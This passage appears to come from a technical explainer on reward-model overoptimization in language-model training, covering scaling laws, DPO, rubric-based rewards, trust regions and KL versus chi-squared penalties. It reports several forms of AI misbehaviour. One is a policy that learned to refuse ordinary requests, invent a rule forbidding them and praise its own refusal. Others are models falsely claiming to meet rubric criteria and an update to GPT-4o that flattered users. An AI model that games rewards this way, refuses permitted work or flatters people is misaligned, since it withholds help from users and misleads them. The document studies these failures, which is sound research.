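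Bastani and colleagues concede that such a sudden drop may be unlikely with a single variable, but argue that many variables leave more room for rare combinations with large errors. Their other example shows that errors can arise even when the formula is right. Refugees go to one of two cities, and their outcomes depend on a personal characteristic but not on the city. Almost all the past refugees went to the same city, so there is little evidence on whether the characteristic matters equally in both. Ridge regression, which keeps coefficients small to stabilize them, divides the effect between the characteristic itself and its interaction with the city. The model's predictions are accurate for past placements, but it also predicts a nonexistent gain from sending some people to the other city. Splitting the data and training a separate model to check the gain doesn't help, because the second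 model divides the effect the same way.

They then simulated a larger refugee programme with 43 locations, designed so that no way of assigning people could improve on random placement. Models trained on the simulated data still predicted employment gains of around 60%. Published studies of real refugee data had used similar methods to estimate gains of 22 to 75%. The simulation shows that the method could have produced those estimates whether or not the gains were real. It doesn't show that the gains were false, and one of the groups behind the studies has since produced estimates that don't rely on a model's predictions. Of 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that optimized decisions with an estimated model, 53 also relied on a model to calculate the benefit.

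An error bound that holds at every point would rule out these failures. If no prediction is wrong by more than ε, the option with the highest prediction is at most 2ε worse than the best one, since the model can overrate the chosen option by ε and underrate the best by ε. An average error gives a similar guarantee only if the optimized policy doesn't concentrate too heavily on options that were rare in the data. Suppose that it makes no option more than C times as likely as it was there. Then

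average squared error under the new policy ≤ C · average squared error in the data

because each squared error counts at most C times as much as before. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) uses a coverage coefficient in this way, as the factor by which optimization can amplify a reward model's training error. If the developer picks the policy with the highest predicted reward among all those that respect the limit C, its true reward is at most 2√(C · average squared error) below that of the best policy among them.

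In the treatment example with t₀ = 0.99, choosing t = 1 every time makes C infinite, so the guarantee puts no limit on the loss. If the policy must instead spread its choices evenly over a tenth of the range, C is 10. The line predicts the highest outcomes for treatments from 0.9 to 1, so the policy chooses those, and their true outcomes average 91. The best possible tenth of the range averages 95, so the policy loses 4 points, much less than the 36 points the guarantee allows.

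For a linear reward model, *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) shows that a response's leverage can replace C. Leverage limits how many times larger the squared error on that response can be than the average squared error in the data. With the best sampling policy, this limit is roughly the number of features. Even then, a model with 4,096 features can have an error about 64 times the typical one, since 64 is the square root of 4,096.

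In the earlier example of a dull answer and an odd one, if the odd answer's one-point lead is a mistake, optimizing with β = 0.1 raises the average squared error from 0.01 to almost 1.

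## What happens when a language model is optimized against a reward model?

The gold reward usually rises at first, then levels off or falls while the proxy reward keeps climbing. Gao and colleagues made the first detailed measurements of this pattern, and many later experiments follow their design. Larger reward models and more data tend to raise the peak gold reward. The decline also appears in methods that use no separate reward model and in newer methods that rely on AI judges.

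### A model in place of the judges

Measuring such a curve with people would take an enormous number of judgments, because each point needs enough of them to detect small differences in quality. Gao and colleagues instead used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). It came from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that trained GPT-3 models to follow instructions. The model scored pairs of responses, and the higher-scoring one always counted as preferred.

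They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. Then they optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, either by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and recorded both scores along the way. Two formulas described the gain in gold reward, with d = √KL as the distance from the initial policy:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

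reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and from one reward model to another. (This β is unrelated to the weight on the KL penalty.) Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n, where the gain is α²/(4β), and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning, where the gain is βd. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. The best-of-n formula was tested more strictly, because Gao and colleagues chose it from results for n up to 1,000 and it then correctly predicted the gold reward for n up to 60,000.

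They show their values of α and β only on charts, but the curved example from the previous section supplies a pair to try. There, the true quality of a response was x − x²/4 and the reward model was a straight line. With α = 1.5 and β = 0.48, the best-of-n formula reproduces the gain in true quality almost exactly:

| n | d | Gain in true quality | d(1.5 − 0.48d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
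| 16 | 1.35 | 1.16 | 1.15 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

The formula predicts a peak gain of 1.17 at d = 1.5/0.96 = 1.56, which is a KL divergence of 2.4 and an n of about 30. The actual peak is a gain of 1.19 at an n of about 35. So a reward model that misses one gentle bend is enough to produce the kind of curve that Gao and colleagues measured, though other errors might produce it too.

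### What moves the peak

Larger reward models had higher peaks. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted all the reward models, while β fell smoothly with reward model size. A small change in β moves the peak a long way because the KL divergence at the peak depends exponentially on α/β. If α/β were 3, the peak would come at a KL divergence of about 55, and reducing β by only 10% would move it to about 106.

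More data also helped, though its effect on α and β was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

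With reinforcement learning, gold reward peaked and then declined at much larger KL divergences than with best-of-n. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare how much two methods have optimized. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike.

Most of their reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. Adding one gave a higher proxy reward at any given distance from the initial policy, but not a higher gold reward. The penalty just made training settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping early would. They caution that this result could be sensitive to their training settings.

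### When the gold model is wrong

A gold model makes the experiment practical, but it is also a fitted model. One prompt in the study was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses was "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. The best of 30,000 was about potholes that let in water and damage passing vehicles, and it scored 0.55. This example shows that gold reward and quality can differ, though one riddle hardly affects an average over many prompts. As a policy moves further from its starting point, the gold model may also be extrapolating.

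The design also omits any difference between the labels people give and what they want. Gao and colleagues add that reward models may share errors, and that the policies in their experiments weren't capable enough to manipulate a reward model strategically.

*AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating human feedback, includes a test in which human preferences supplied both the training labels and the final evaluation. As models were optimized further against the reward model, they won more comparisons up to a point and then fewer. Simulated annotators with built-in variability produced the same pattern, but plain GPT-4 labels did not. With the GPT-4 labels, picking the best of 1,024 responses looked much better than reinforcement learning, contrary to the human results. The paper suggests that inconsistent labels, both between annotators and from the same annotator, made the reward model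 worse.

Label noise can't be the whole explanation, though. Gao and colleagues always labeled the response their gold model scored higher as the better one, and their policies still overoptimized.

### Training on preferences directly

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model. It takes the expression for the reward derived earlier, r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z (β is again the weight on the KL penalty), and substitutes it into the Bradley–Terry model. The log Z terms cancel, which leaves a loss that depends only on the policy:

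−log σ(β log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)])

Developers can minimize this loss on a fixed set of labelled pairs, without sampling or scoring any new responses.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that overoptimization occurs even when no reward model ever scores an unfamiliar response. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods (IPO and SLiC) with seven penalty weights each. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the penalty weakened and the KL divergence grew, the models' win rate rose and then fell. Models with weak penalties often did best after training on only a quarter of the data. The smallest model got worse almost immediately, while the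 largest showed little or no decline when trained with IPO.

This may happen because the loss function depends only on the difference between two log-ratios. The loss can therefore fall while both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor. Several research groups have observed this. Probabilities must add up to one, so other responses then become more likely, and some of them may be unlike anything in the labelled pairs. Rafailov and colleagues found that the models improved at first as the preferred responses became less likely, and got worse only later.

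Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so the data don't favour either of those two.

### What overoptimized text looks like

Excessive length is the most familiar symptom of overoptimization. OpenAI's researchers had seen optimized policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better. In the summarization experiments, smaller models' implicit rewards followed length more closely than larger models' did. Correcting for length didn't stop the overoptimization, so the models must have exploited other features too.

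*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also lists made-up reasoning and sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or flattering them to win their approval. Another symptom is that outputs become too similar. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing models against AI judges. In one run, 94% of the stories shared an opening line when the gold score was highest. A reader of a single story might never notice this, and a judge that compares two stories at a time cannot detect it.

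The best-known case of sycophancy is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

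The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Results looked good in automated tests and in an A/B test that gave the new version to a small share of users. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

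The episode shows that a model can score well on its developer's measures and still behave in a way the developer considers clearly worse. It doesn't show that further optimization made a good model bad, because OpenAI changed several things at once and its account includes no scores from different stages of training. It also isn't a clear case of extrapolation. The users in the A/B test liked the model, so the ratings may have predicted people's immediate reactions quite accurately. In that case, the error was treating those reactions as a measure of what was good for users.

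### Rubrics

Developers increasingly train models with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt. A language model, called the verifier, checks each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. Explicit criteria make the reward easier to inspect, but the policy can exploit the list. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that meeting easy criteria can make up for missing a critical one. If naming the right drug is worth 5 points and three routine warnings are worth 2 points each, an answer with the warnings and the wrong drug outscores one that only names the right drug.

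In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated errors in applying a rubric from gaps in the rubric itself. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with either a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three stronger models then applied the same rubrics to the same answers. Before training, the weak verifier agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and the strong verifier agreed on 92% of both.

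With the weak verifier, the training reward rose steeply while the panel's score levelled off. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria the verifier had newly marked as met. On medical questions, the share of these that all three panel members rejected grew from 39% to 65%. With the strong verifier, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with criteria written by physicians, the model trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong verifier was still improving when training ended.

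The strong verifier didn't solve the second problem. The panel preferred the trained medical model to the original on 86% of prompts when it compared answers using the rubrics, but without them it preferred the original on 78%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.1 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 2.9 lower for conciseness and 0.9 lower for factual correctness.

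About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for things an answer should contain, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving things out. During training, the answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. About three quarters of HealthBench's weight is also for content that should be present, so its rising score doesn't prove that the answers got better overall.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They gave the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and measured how much less likely it would have been to write the same answers without it. This gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the panel score's peak in every run. By contrast, the weak verifier's score kept rising until the end or very near it.

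*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that increasingly claimed to have satisfied the rubric even when the required derivation was missing. By step 600, all eight sampled answers received full marks on 41% of prompts, so training could not use the rubric score to tell those answers apart. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly leaving out criteria during training to make such exploitation harder.

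### Larger judges and longer reasoning

An AI judge can also score whole answers without a rubric. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on scores from a much larger gold judge, then trained policies against these smaller judges. Among judges that gave a score immediately, larger ones generally led to policies whose gold scores peaked higher and fell later. Every policy had still overoptimized severely by the end, and adding a KL penalty didn't prevent it.

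Even when the training judge reasoned before scoring, one policy learned to exploit both it and the gold judge. The gold judge's scores kept rising with the training judge's, and rose faster after about 700 to 1,000 steps, so a chart of the two rewards would have shown a complete success. But when Liu and colleagues read the policy's answers, they found that it had learned to refuse ordinary requests, invent a rule that forbade them, and add a note praising its own refusal. It did this in all of the more than 100 examples they inspected. The gold judge gave these answers high scores even after the researchers added instructions to counter the trick. GPT-4.1, judging a public creative-writing benchmark, preferred the same policy to a much stronger model about 90% of the time.

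Raychev and colleagues found the opposite ranking of the two types of judge. Their gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit users' votes for stories. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with it more often on a fixed set of stories, but judges that answered immediately produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two types had also been trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause. Even within one type, accuracy was a poor guide to policy quality. A reasoning judge that was 79% accurate trained a better policy than its later, 82% accurate version.

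Making the judge larger generally helped here too, even when it was already larger than the policy. But when a different model compared stories from the two types of policy, it chose those from policies trained with the immediate judges in only 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance.

### When a program can check the answer

Mathematics problems allow a direct comparison between an AI judge and a reward for correct answers. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics problems. In most runs, the reward came from a judge that saw the solution but not the right answer. In a few others, it came from checking the final answer. These are the results for a policy with 1.5 billion parameters after 150 steps, on problems it hadn't trained on:

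| Source of the reward | Correct answers, before and after | Answers the judge accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-billion-parameter judge | 61% → 43% | 78% → 99% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge | 61% → 59% | 69% → 90% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |
| Check of the final answer | 61% → 65% | – |

A larger judge from the same family did less damage, but average accuracy never rose by more than 4 points in any of the 12 combinations of judge and policy. On a larger set of 500 problems, using answer checking as the reward raised this policy's accuracy by 5.4 points. A smaller policy showed no clear gain with either kind of reward. The strongest judge accepted one answer in which the reasoning was correct but the sum of 5, 8 and 28 was given as 31 instead of 41.

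Wang doesn't call this overoptimization in Gao and colleagues' sense, because there was no clear improvement before the decline. When the reward was a check of the final answer, the larger policy's accuracy hadn't started to fall after 150 steps. That suggests checkable rewards avoid this failure, but the runs were too short and the models too small to show whether a different one would appear later. Checking the final answer also doesn't test whether the explanation is clear or the reasoning is sound.

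### Selection or bias error?

When errors are normal and equally large, selection still lets the gold reward rise in almost a straight line with d, whereas bias from a missed bend makes it turn down. Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall in their formulas' α mostly to selection, and the β term mostly to reward models failing on unfamiliar responses. The fit supports this interpretation but can't confirm it, because errors of unequal size can also make the gold reward fall.

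More data should reduce variance error, so how the peak depends on the amount of data is another clue. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold reward rose in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow, since √(log M) increases by only a quarter between 3,000 and 300,000 comparisons.

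They derive this rate from a model of pure selection. Each response has an independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any one prompt. The gain in gold reward is then at most

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the limit on KL divergence. The K part says that a policy close to the reference policy can select only so strongly. The other part reflects how few responses the data cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the best of N normal draws is roughly √(2 log N) standard deviations above average.

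Aouad and colleagues see their results as evidence that optimizing a reward is much like choosing the best of many random draws with noisy information. Their theory explains why the gains run out, but not why the gold reward would fall. The theory treats the qualities of different responses as independent, so comparing some responses gives no information about others, and there is no fitted surface to extrapolate. The experiment doesn't isolate noise either, because the extra comparisons came from new prompts and so widened the sampled region as well as reducing variance error. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well as √(log M).

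Other evidence points to systematic errors. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes in the policy's favour as the strong one, but both made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. Typically, they accepted answers that met only one part of a two-part requirement, or gave credit for something the answer only implied. The proportions hardly changed during training. Random errors would be unlikely to form such a stable pattern.

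Training can also exploit systematic errors, or bias error, among responses that the starting policy could already produce. Wang's judges accepted between 16% and 56% of wrong answers before training began. Training made the policies produce more of the kinds of wrong answer that the judges accepted, and by steps 101 to 150 the judges accepted between 47% and 99% of wrong answers.

The rescoring test from the previous section would separate variance error from bias error more clearly. If several reward models trained on fresh labels rescored the optimized responses, the average drop in score would measure variance error, and the remaining gap to the gold reward would measure bias error. Gao and colleagues' curves can't show this split because they compare each proxy only with the gold model.

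## Does limiting the distance travelled protect the optimizer?

A distance limit works best when the optimizer repeatedly checks its predictions against actual results and adjusts the limit accordingly. Numerical optimizers do this with trust regions. Language-model developers usually penalize distance from a reference policy without such a check. The KL divergence they penalize can also stay small while a policy starts giving responses that the reference policy would almost never produce.

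### The best prediction at each distance

Steepest ascent follows a straight line because a plane has the same uphill direction everywhere. On a second-order surface, the best direction changes with distance from the centre. Ridge analysis, which A. E. Hoerl proposed in 1959, finds the highest prediction at each distance R. Hoerl stated some of its properties without proof, and Draper's *"Ridge Analysis" of Response Surfaces* (1963) supplied the proofs and a simpler derivation.

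Write the fitted surface as

ŷ = b₀ + x'b + x'Bx

where b holds the linear coefficients, and B is a symmetric matrix with the coefficients of the squares on its diagonal and half of each product coefficient elsewhere. Maximizing ŷ on the sphere x'x = R², with a multiplier λ, gives

(B − λI)x = −b/2

Solving this for a chosen R is awkward, so Draper has the experimenter pick λ, solve the equations for x, and then calculate R and ŷ. If λ is above the largest eigenvalue of B, x has the highest prediction on the sphere of radius R. The eigenvalues are the curvatures that canonical analysis finds. As λ falls from infinity towards the largest eigenvalue, R grows from zero, so a few values of λ are enough to plot the best prediction against R. The slope of that plot is 2λR.

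*Steepest Ascent and Ridge Analysis* applies the method to a chemical process with four factors. The 25 runs went out to 1.4 coded units on each factor.

| R | λ | Best prediction | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 40.2 | 8.3 |
| 1.0 | 5.88 | 50.6 | 7.8 |
| 1.4 | 4.83 | 55.6 | 9.6 |
| 2.0 | 4.11 | 64.6 | 16.5 |

The fitted surface is a saddle, so the best prediction keeps rising however large R becomes. The textbook describes predictions beyond R = 1.4 as risky and suggests centring new runs near the best point at that distance. Ridge analysis shows the model's best prediction at each R, but the experimenter has to judge how far out to trust those predictions.

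### Trust regions

Numerical analysts call maximizing a quadratic model within a fixed distance the trust-region subproblem. Its solution is the same as in ridge analysis, except the optimizer searches the whole ball and not only its surface, so it can stop at a peak inside the ball, where λ is zero. *A different view of ridge analysis from numerical optimization* (2003) used trust-region algorithms for ridge analysis, partly because they handle a "hard case" where the classical procedure fails.

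The surface ŷ = x₁² + x₂ is a small example of the hard case. Its largest eigenvalue is 1, and every λ above 1 gives x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1/(2λ), so R stays below 0.5. When R is greater than 0.5, the maximum has λ = 1, with x₂ = 0.5 and x₁ = ±√(R² − 0.25). A search restricted to λ > 1 would miss both points.

A trust-region optimizer solves the subproblem repeatedly and takes a new measurement each time:

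1. It builds a model around the current point and searches for the highest prediction within a radius Δ.
2. It measures the true value at the point it finds and calculates ρ = (actual gain) / (predicted gain).
3. If ρ is above a small threshold, such as 0.1, the optimizer moves to the new point. Otherwise it stays where it is.
4. If ρ is below 0.25, it shrinks Δ. If ρ is above 0.75 and the step went all the way to the edge, it enlarges Δ, typically doubling it. In between, it leaves Δ alone.

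The exact thresholds are conventional. If the model has the right slope at the current point and the true function is smooth, a small enough radius will bring ρ close to 1, so a rejected step uses only one measurement.

The last step of the plasma-etching experiment raised the measured rate by 90 and the predicted rate by 95.1. The ratio of these increases, ρ, was 0.95, so a trust-region optimizer would have enlarged the region. The close agreement may have been luck, because repeated runs at the centre of that design had a standard deviation of about 25, which gives ρ a standard error of 0.38.

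With exact measurements, the ratio shows the kind of error that a proxy score does not. In the earlier example, the true response is x − x²/4 and the fitted line is x − 1/4, so each one-unit step has a predicted gain of 1. The first three steps from x = 0 have ratios of 0.75, 0.25 and −0.25. The optimizer would reject the step to x = 3 and stay at x = 2, the true peak, even if it never refitted the line.

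Noise means the test needs many runs. On NIST's first plane, a one-unit step predicts a gain of 11.2 points, and single runs have a standard deviation of 7.5. One run at each end would give ρ a standard error of 0.95, so the engineer would need about 14 runs at each end to reduce it to 0.25.

Engineers also use trust regions when the measurement is a slow, detailed computer simulation and the model is a faster approximation (a surrogate). Natalia Alexandrov and colleagues set out a framework in 1998 that requires the surrogate to match the simulation's value and slope at the current point. Under fairly mild conditions, the method then converges to a point where the simulation's slope is zero, even if the surrogate is poor elsewhere. That point may be only a local optimum, and the simulation may differ from the real object.

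### What the limits in language-model training check

Reinforcement learning algorithms limit how much a policy changes in each update, while the KL penalty limits how far it drifts from the reference policy over the whole of training. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), from 2015, places a ceiling on the average KL divergence between the policies before and after an update. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) uses a simpler device. If u is the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, and A is how much better than expected the result was, PPO maximizes the average of

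min(u·A, clip(u, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

where clip holds u between its two limits. With the common choice ε = 0.2, the policy gains nothing more from making a successful token over 20% more likely in one update.

Each update starts from the policy produced by the last one, so these limits don't restrict the total distance travelled. A token with a probability of 0.1% could become nearly certain after 38 increases of 20%. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) explains why training needs a separate penalty. The per-update limit keeps the estimates of A reliable, since they come from responses that the previous policy produced. But even accurate estimates of A can be based on the wrong reward. The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy where the reward model's errors are small.

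Neither limit includes the check against the true objective that a trust region has. TRPO shortens an update that fails to improve its objective, but it estimates that objective from responses it has already collected. PPO draws new responses after each update, but the reward model scores them, so the measured gain is still a prediction. Developers often adjust β during training to hold the KL divergence near a target, but this doesn't test whether the target is a good one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes PPO with a KL penalty as the usual arrangement and recommends held-out human judgments for the final system, when the policy has already travelled the whole distance.

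Developers could calculate ρ from gold scores at intermediate checkpoints. In Wang's experiments with judges of mathematics answers, the smallest judge's acceptance rate rose by 21 points over 150 training steps while accuracy fell by 18, so ρ was −0.86. For the two larger judges, ρ was −0.1 and 0. A trust-region optimizer would have rejected all three policies and tried a shorter step.

### A cheap way to go a long way

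The KL divergence is an average, so a rare but extreme change adds little to it. Suppose that a policy copies the reference policy 99% of the time and otherwise gives one fixed response, to which the reference policy assigns probability q. Its KL divergence is about

0.01 · log(0.01/q) − 0.01

If q is e⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 5 × 10²¹, this comes to only 0.44 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). Keeping the best of three responses from the reference policy gives almost the same divergence, 0.43 nats, but produces only responses that the reference policy might plausibly have written.

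The chi-squared divergence depends on the average of π/π_ref rather than the average of its logarithm. It is about 5 × 10¹⁷ for the policy with the strange response and 0.8 for the best-of-three policy.

This matters when the reward model overrates the strange response. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, overrating it by 5 points is enough for the optimal policy to produce it half the time. Training has to find the response first, and random sampling would almost never produce it. But each update can make slightly stranger responses more common, which makes still stranger ones more likely to be sampled.

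### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa and colleagues studied reward models that occasionally make enormous errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−at) with a > 0. They proved that when the reference policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, any average reward, however high, can be achieved by a policy whose KL divergence from the reference policy is as close to zero as you like.

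Suppose that a score exceeds t with probability 1/t³, so that scores above 1,000 are one in a billion. A policy that produces them 1% of the time raises the average score by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15. A policy that produces scores above 100,000 just 0.01% of the time gains the same 15 points with a divergence of only 0.0024, because the scores grow faster than the divergence needed to reach them. If scores were instead normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the largest possible gain would be √(2·KL), which is 0.55 for the first divergence and 0.07 for the second.

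Almost all of such a policy's responses are still ordinary. If the true quality of responses is light-tailed, the small KL divergence also means that average quality barely changes, even as the proxy reward goes to infinity. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. They prove that these policies exist, but not that training would find one, and they think it more likely that reward and divergence would both keep growing.

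They also prove a reassuring result. If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. The independence condition is hard to relax. In their counterexample, quality is standard normal, and the reward model makes errors (with a variance of 4) only on responses whose quality lies between −1 and 1. The errors average zero at every level of quality. Yet the highest scores go to mediocre responses with lucky errors, so choosing ever higher scores drives the average quality towards 1 and no further. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but among the mediocre responses the best ones still have an advantage.)

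Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal. Scores of random token strings were harder to classify with the larger model. They also searched automatically for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. It was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average score by about 0.02.

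So these two models show little sign of catastrophic Goodhart, although the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts and newer reward models could differ. A developer can also rule it out by placing upper and lower limits on the reward, but those limits don't prevent ordinary overoptimization. Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric rewards couldn't exceed 100%, and the policy trained with the weak verifier still got worse. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the declines in Gao and colleagues' experiments probably came from errors that depend on quality. They also conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

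### Chi-squared penalties

A chi-squared penalty comes with a guarantee that KL lacks. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume only that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation r under the reference policy. Let G be the gain in true reward over the reference policy, Ĝ the gain in proxy reward, and σ and σ̂ the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy. Then

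G/σ ≥ (1/r) · [Ĝ/σ̂ − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

The proxy gain must exceed a penalty for distance, and the penalty is larger when the correlation is weaker. This is illustrated by the curved example, where r² is 8/9 and the chi-squared divergence of best-of-n is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1).

| n | χ² | Gain in proxy reward | Guaranteed gain in true quality | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.03 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
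| 16 | 7.3 | 1.77 | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 100 | 49 | 2.51 | 0.19 | 1.14 |
| 1,000 | 499 | 3.24 | −4.73 | 0.83 |

The guaranteed gain is highest at about n = 14. A developer who stopped there would gain 1.15, close to the best possible gain of 1.19, without measuring the quality of any optimized response.

The developer needs to know r, but can estimate it from gold judgments of ordinary responses. A bigger limitation is that the guarantee is weak for a mediocre reward model. If r is 0.5 and scores are normally distributed, the guaranteed gain from best-of-n peaks at 0.14 standard deviations, when n = 3. The true gain could be far larger, as it is when the errors are independent noise, because the guarantee is for the worst case.

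Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in several simulated tasks and in RLHF, where a larger reward model supplied the true reward. With no penalty, the language model's true reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16. The best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty to 16.94. The difference between the penalties is smaller than the standard deviation across KL runs (0.27), so the experiment mainly shows that either penalty is much better than none. The researchers also used the true reward to choose the best weight for each penalty, so these results already depend on checking against it.

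The choice of distance measure made a larger difference in some tasks. In a simulation of diabetes care, the proxy reward gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less insulin at each step hardly changed the policy's actions, but over time it left patients with dangerous glucose levels. The table shows the true reward in thousands, where higher is better.

| Penalty | KL | Chi-squared |
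|---|---|---|
| On differences in actions | −73.4 | −74.8 |
| On differences in how often the policy reaches each situation and acts in it | −48.9 | −47.6 |

The starting policy scored −72.6, so penalizing actions did not improve on it, whichever divergence the researchers used. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two rows would be the same. They differ for an agent that takes many steps, because its early actions change the situations it meets later. Nobody can calculate the divergence exactly in such settings, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it by training a classifier to distinguish the two policies' behaviour, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) does the same.

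### Chi-squared without a reward model

Developers can add a chi-squared penalty to DPO by changing one line. DPO's loss contains β log z for each response, where z = π/π_ref. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, replace log z with z + log z, which corresponds to penalizing half the chi-squared divergence along with the KL divergence. The optimal policy then satisfies

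r = β(z + log z) + a constant for each prompt

When z is large, the logarithm hardly matters, so under the mixed penalty a response's probability grows in proportion to its reward, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. In the example of a dull answer and an odd one with a one-point lead, the odd answer's share at β = 0.1 is 8.7% under the mixed penalty and over 99% under the KL penalty. If the lead is genuine, a developer using the mixed penalty misses most of the possible gain and would have to lower β to 0.01 to raise the odd answer's share to 93%.

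Huang and colleagues illustrate the benefit of the mixed penalty with a reference policy that gives a safe response half the time and two risky ones rarely. One risky response is excellent and the other is worthless. If no labelled pair contains either, the reward model may have them the wrong way round. If it does, and each has a reference probability of 5% and β is 0.1, the KL penalty gives the worthless response 94% and the safe one 6%, while the mixed penalty gives them 26% and 72%. The KL penalty never gives the safe response more than about 63%, whatever the value of β. With β at 0.1, it also reproduces a pattern seen in DPO training, because the safe response becomes less likely even though it is in the data.

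They prove that with n labelled pairs, their method falls short of any comparison policy by an amount that shrinks as √(C/n), where C is the average-ratio version of the coverage coefficient for the comparison policy only. Unlike DPO, the method is therefore guaranteed to compete with any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies poorly.

The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the labelled responses came from the reference policy, and that the family of policies includes the best one under the mixed penalty. The last assumption means that the implicit reward model has the right form. So the guarantee covers variance error, including rewards that the data don't determine, but not bias error. Its constant also grows as e^(2R), where R is the range of the true reward, so a range of 5 points gives a factor of about 22,000.

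Laidlaw and colleagues' inequality does cover bias error, because it makes no assumption about why the two rewards differ. It requires a measured correlation instead.

### Aiming for a score

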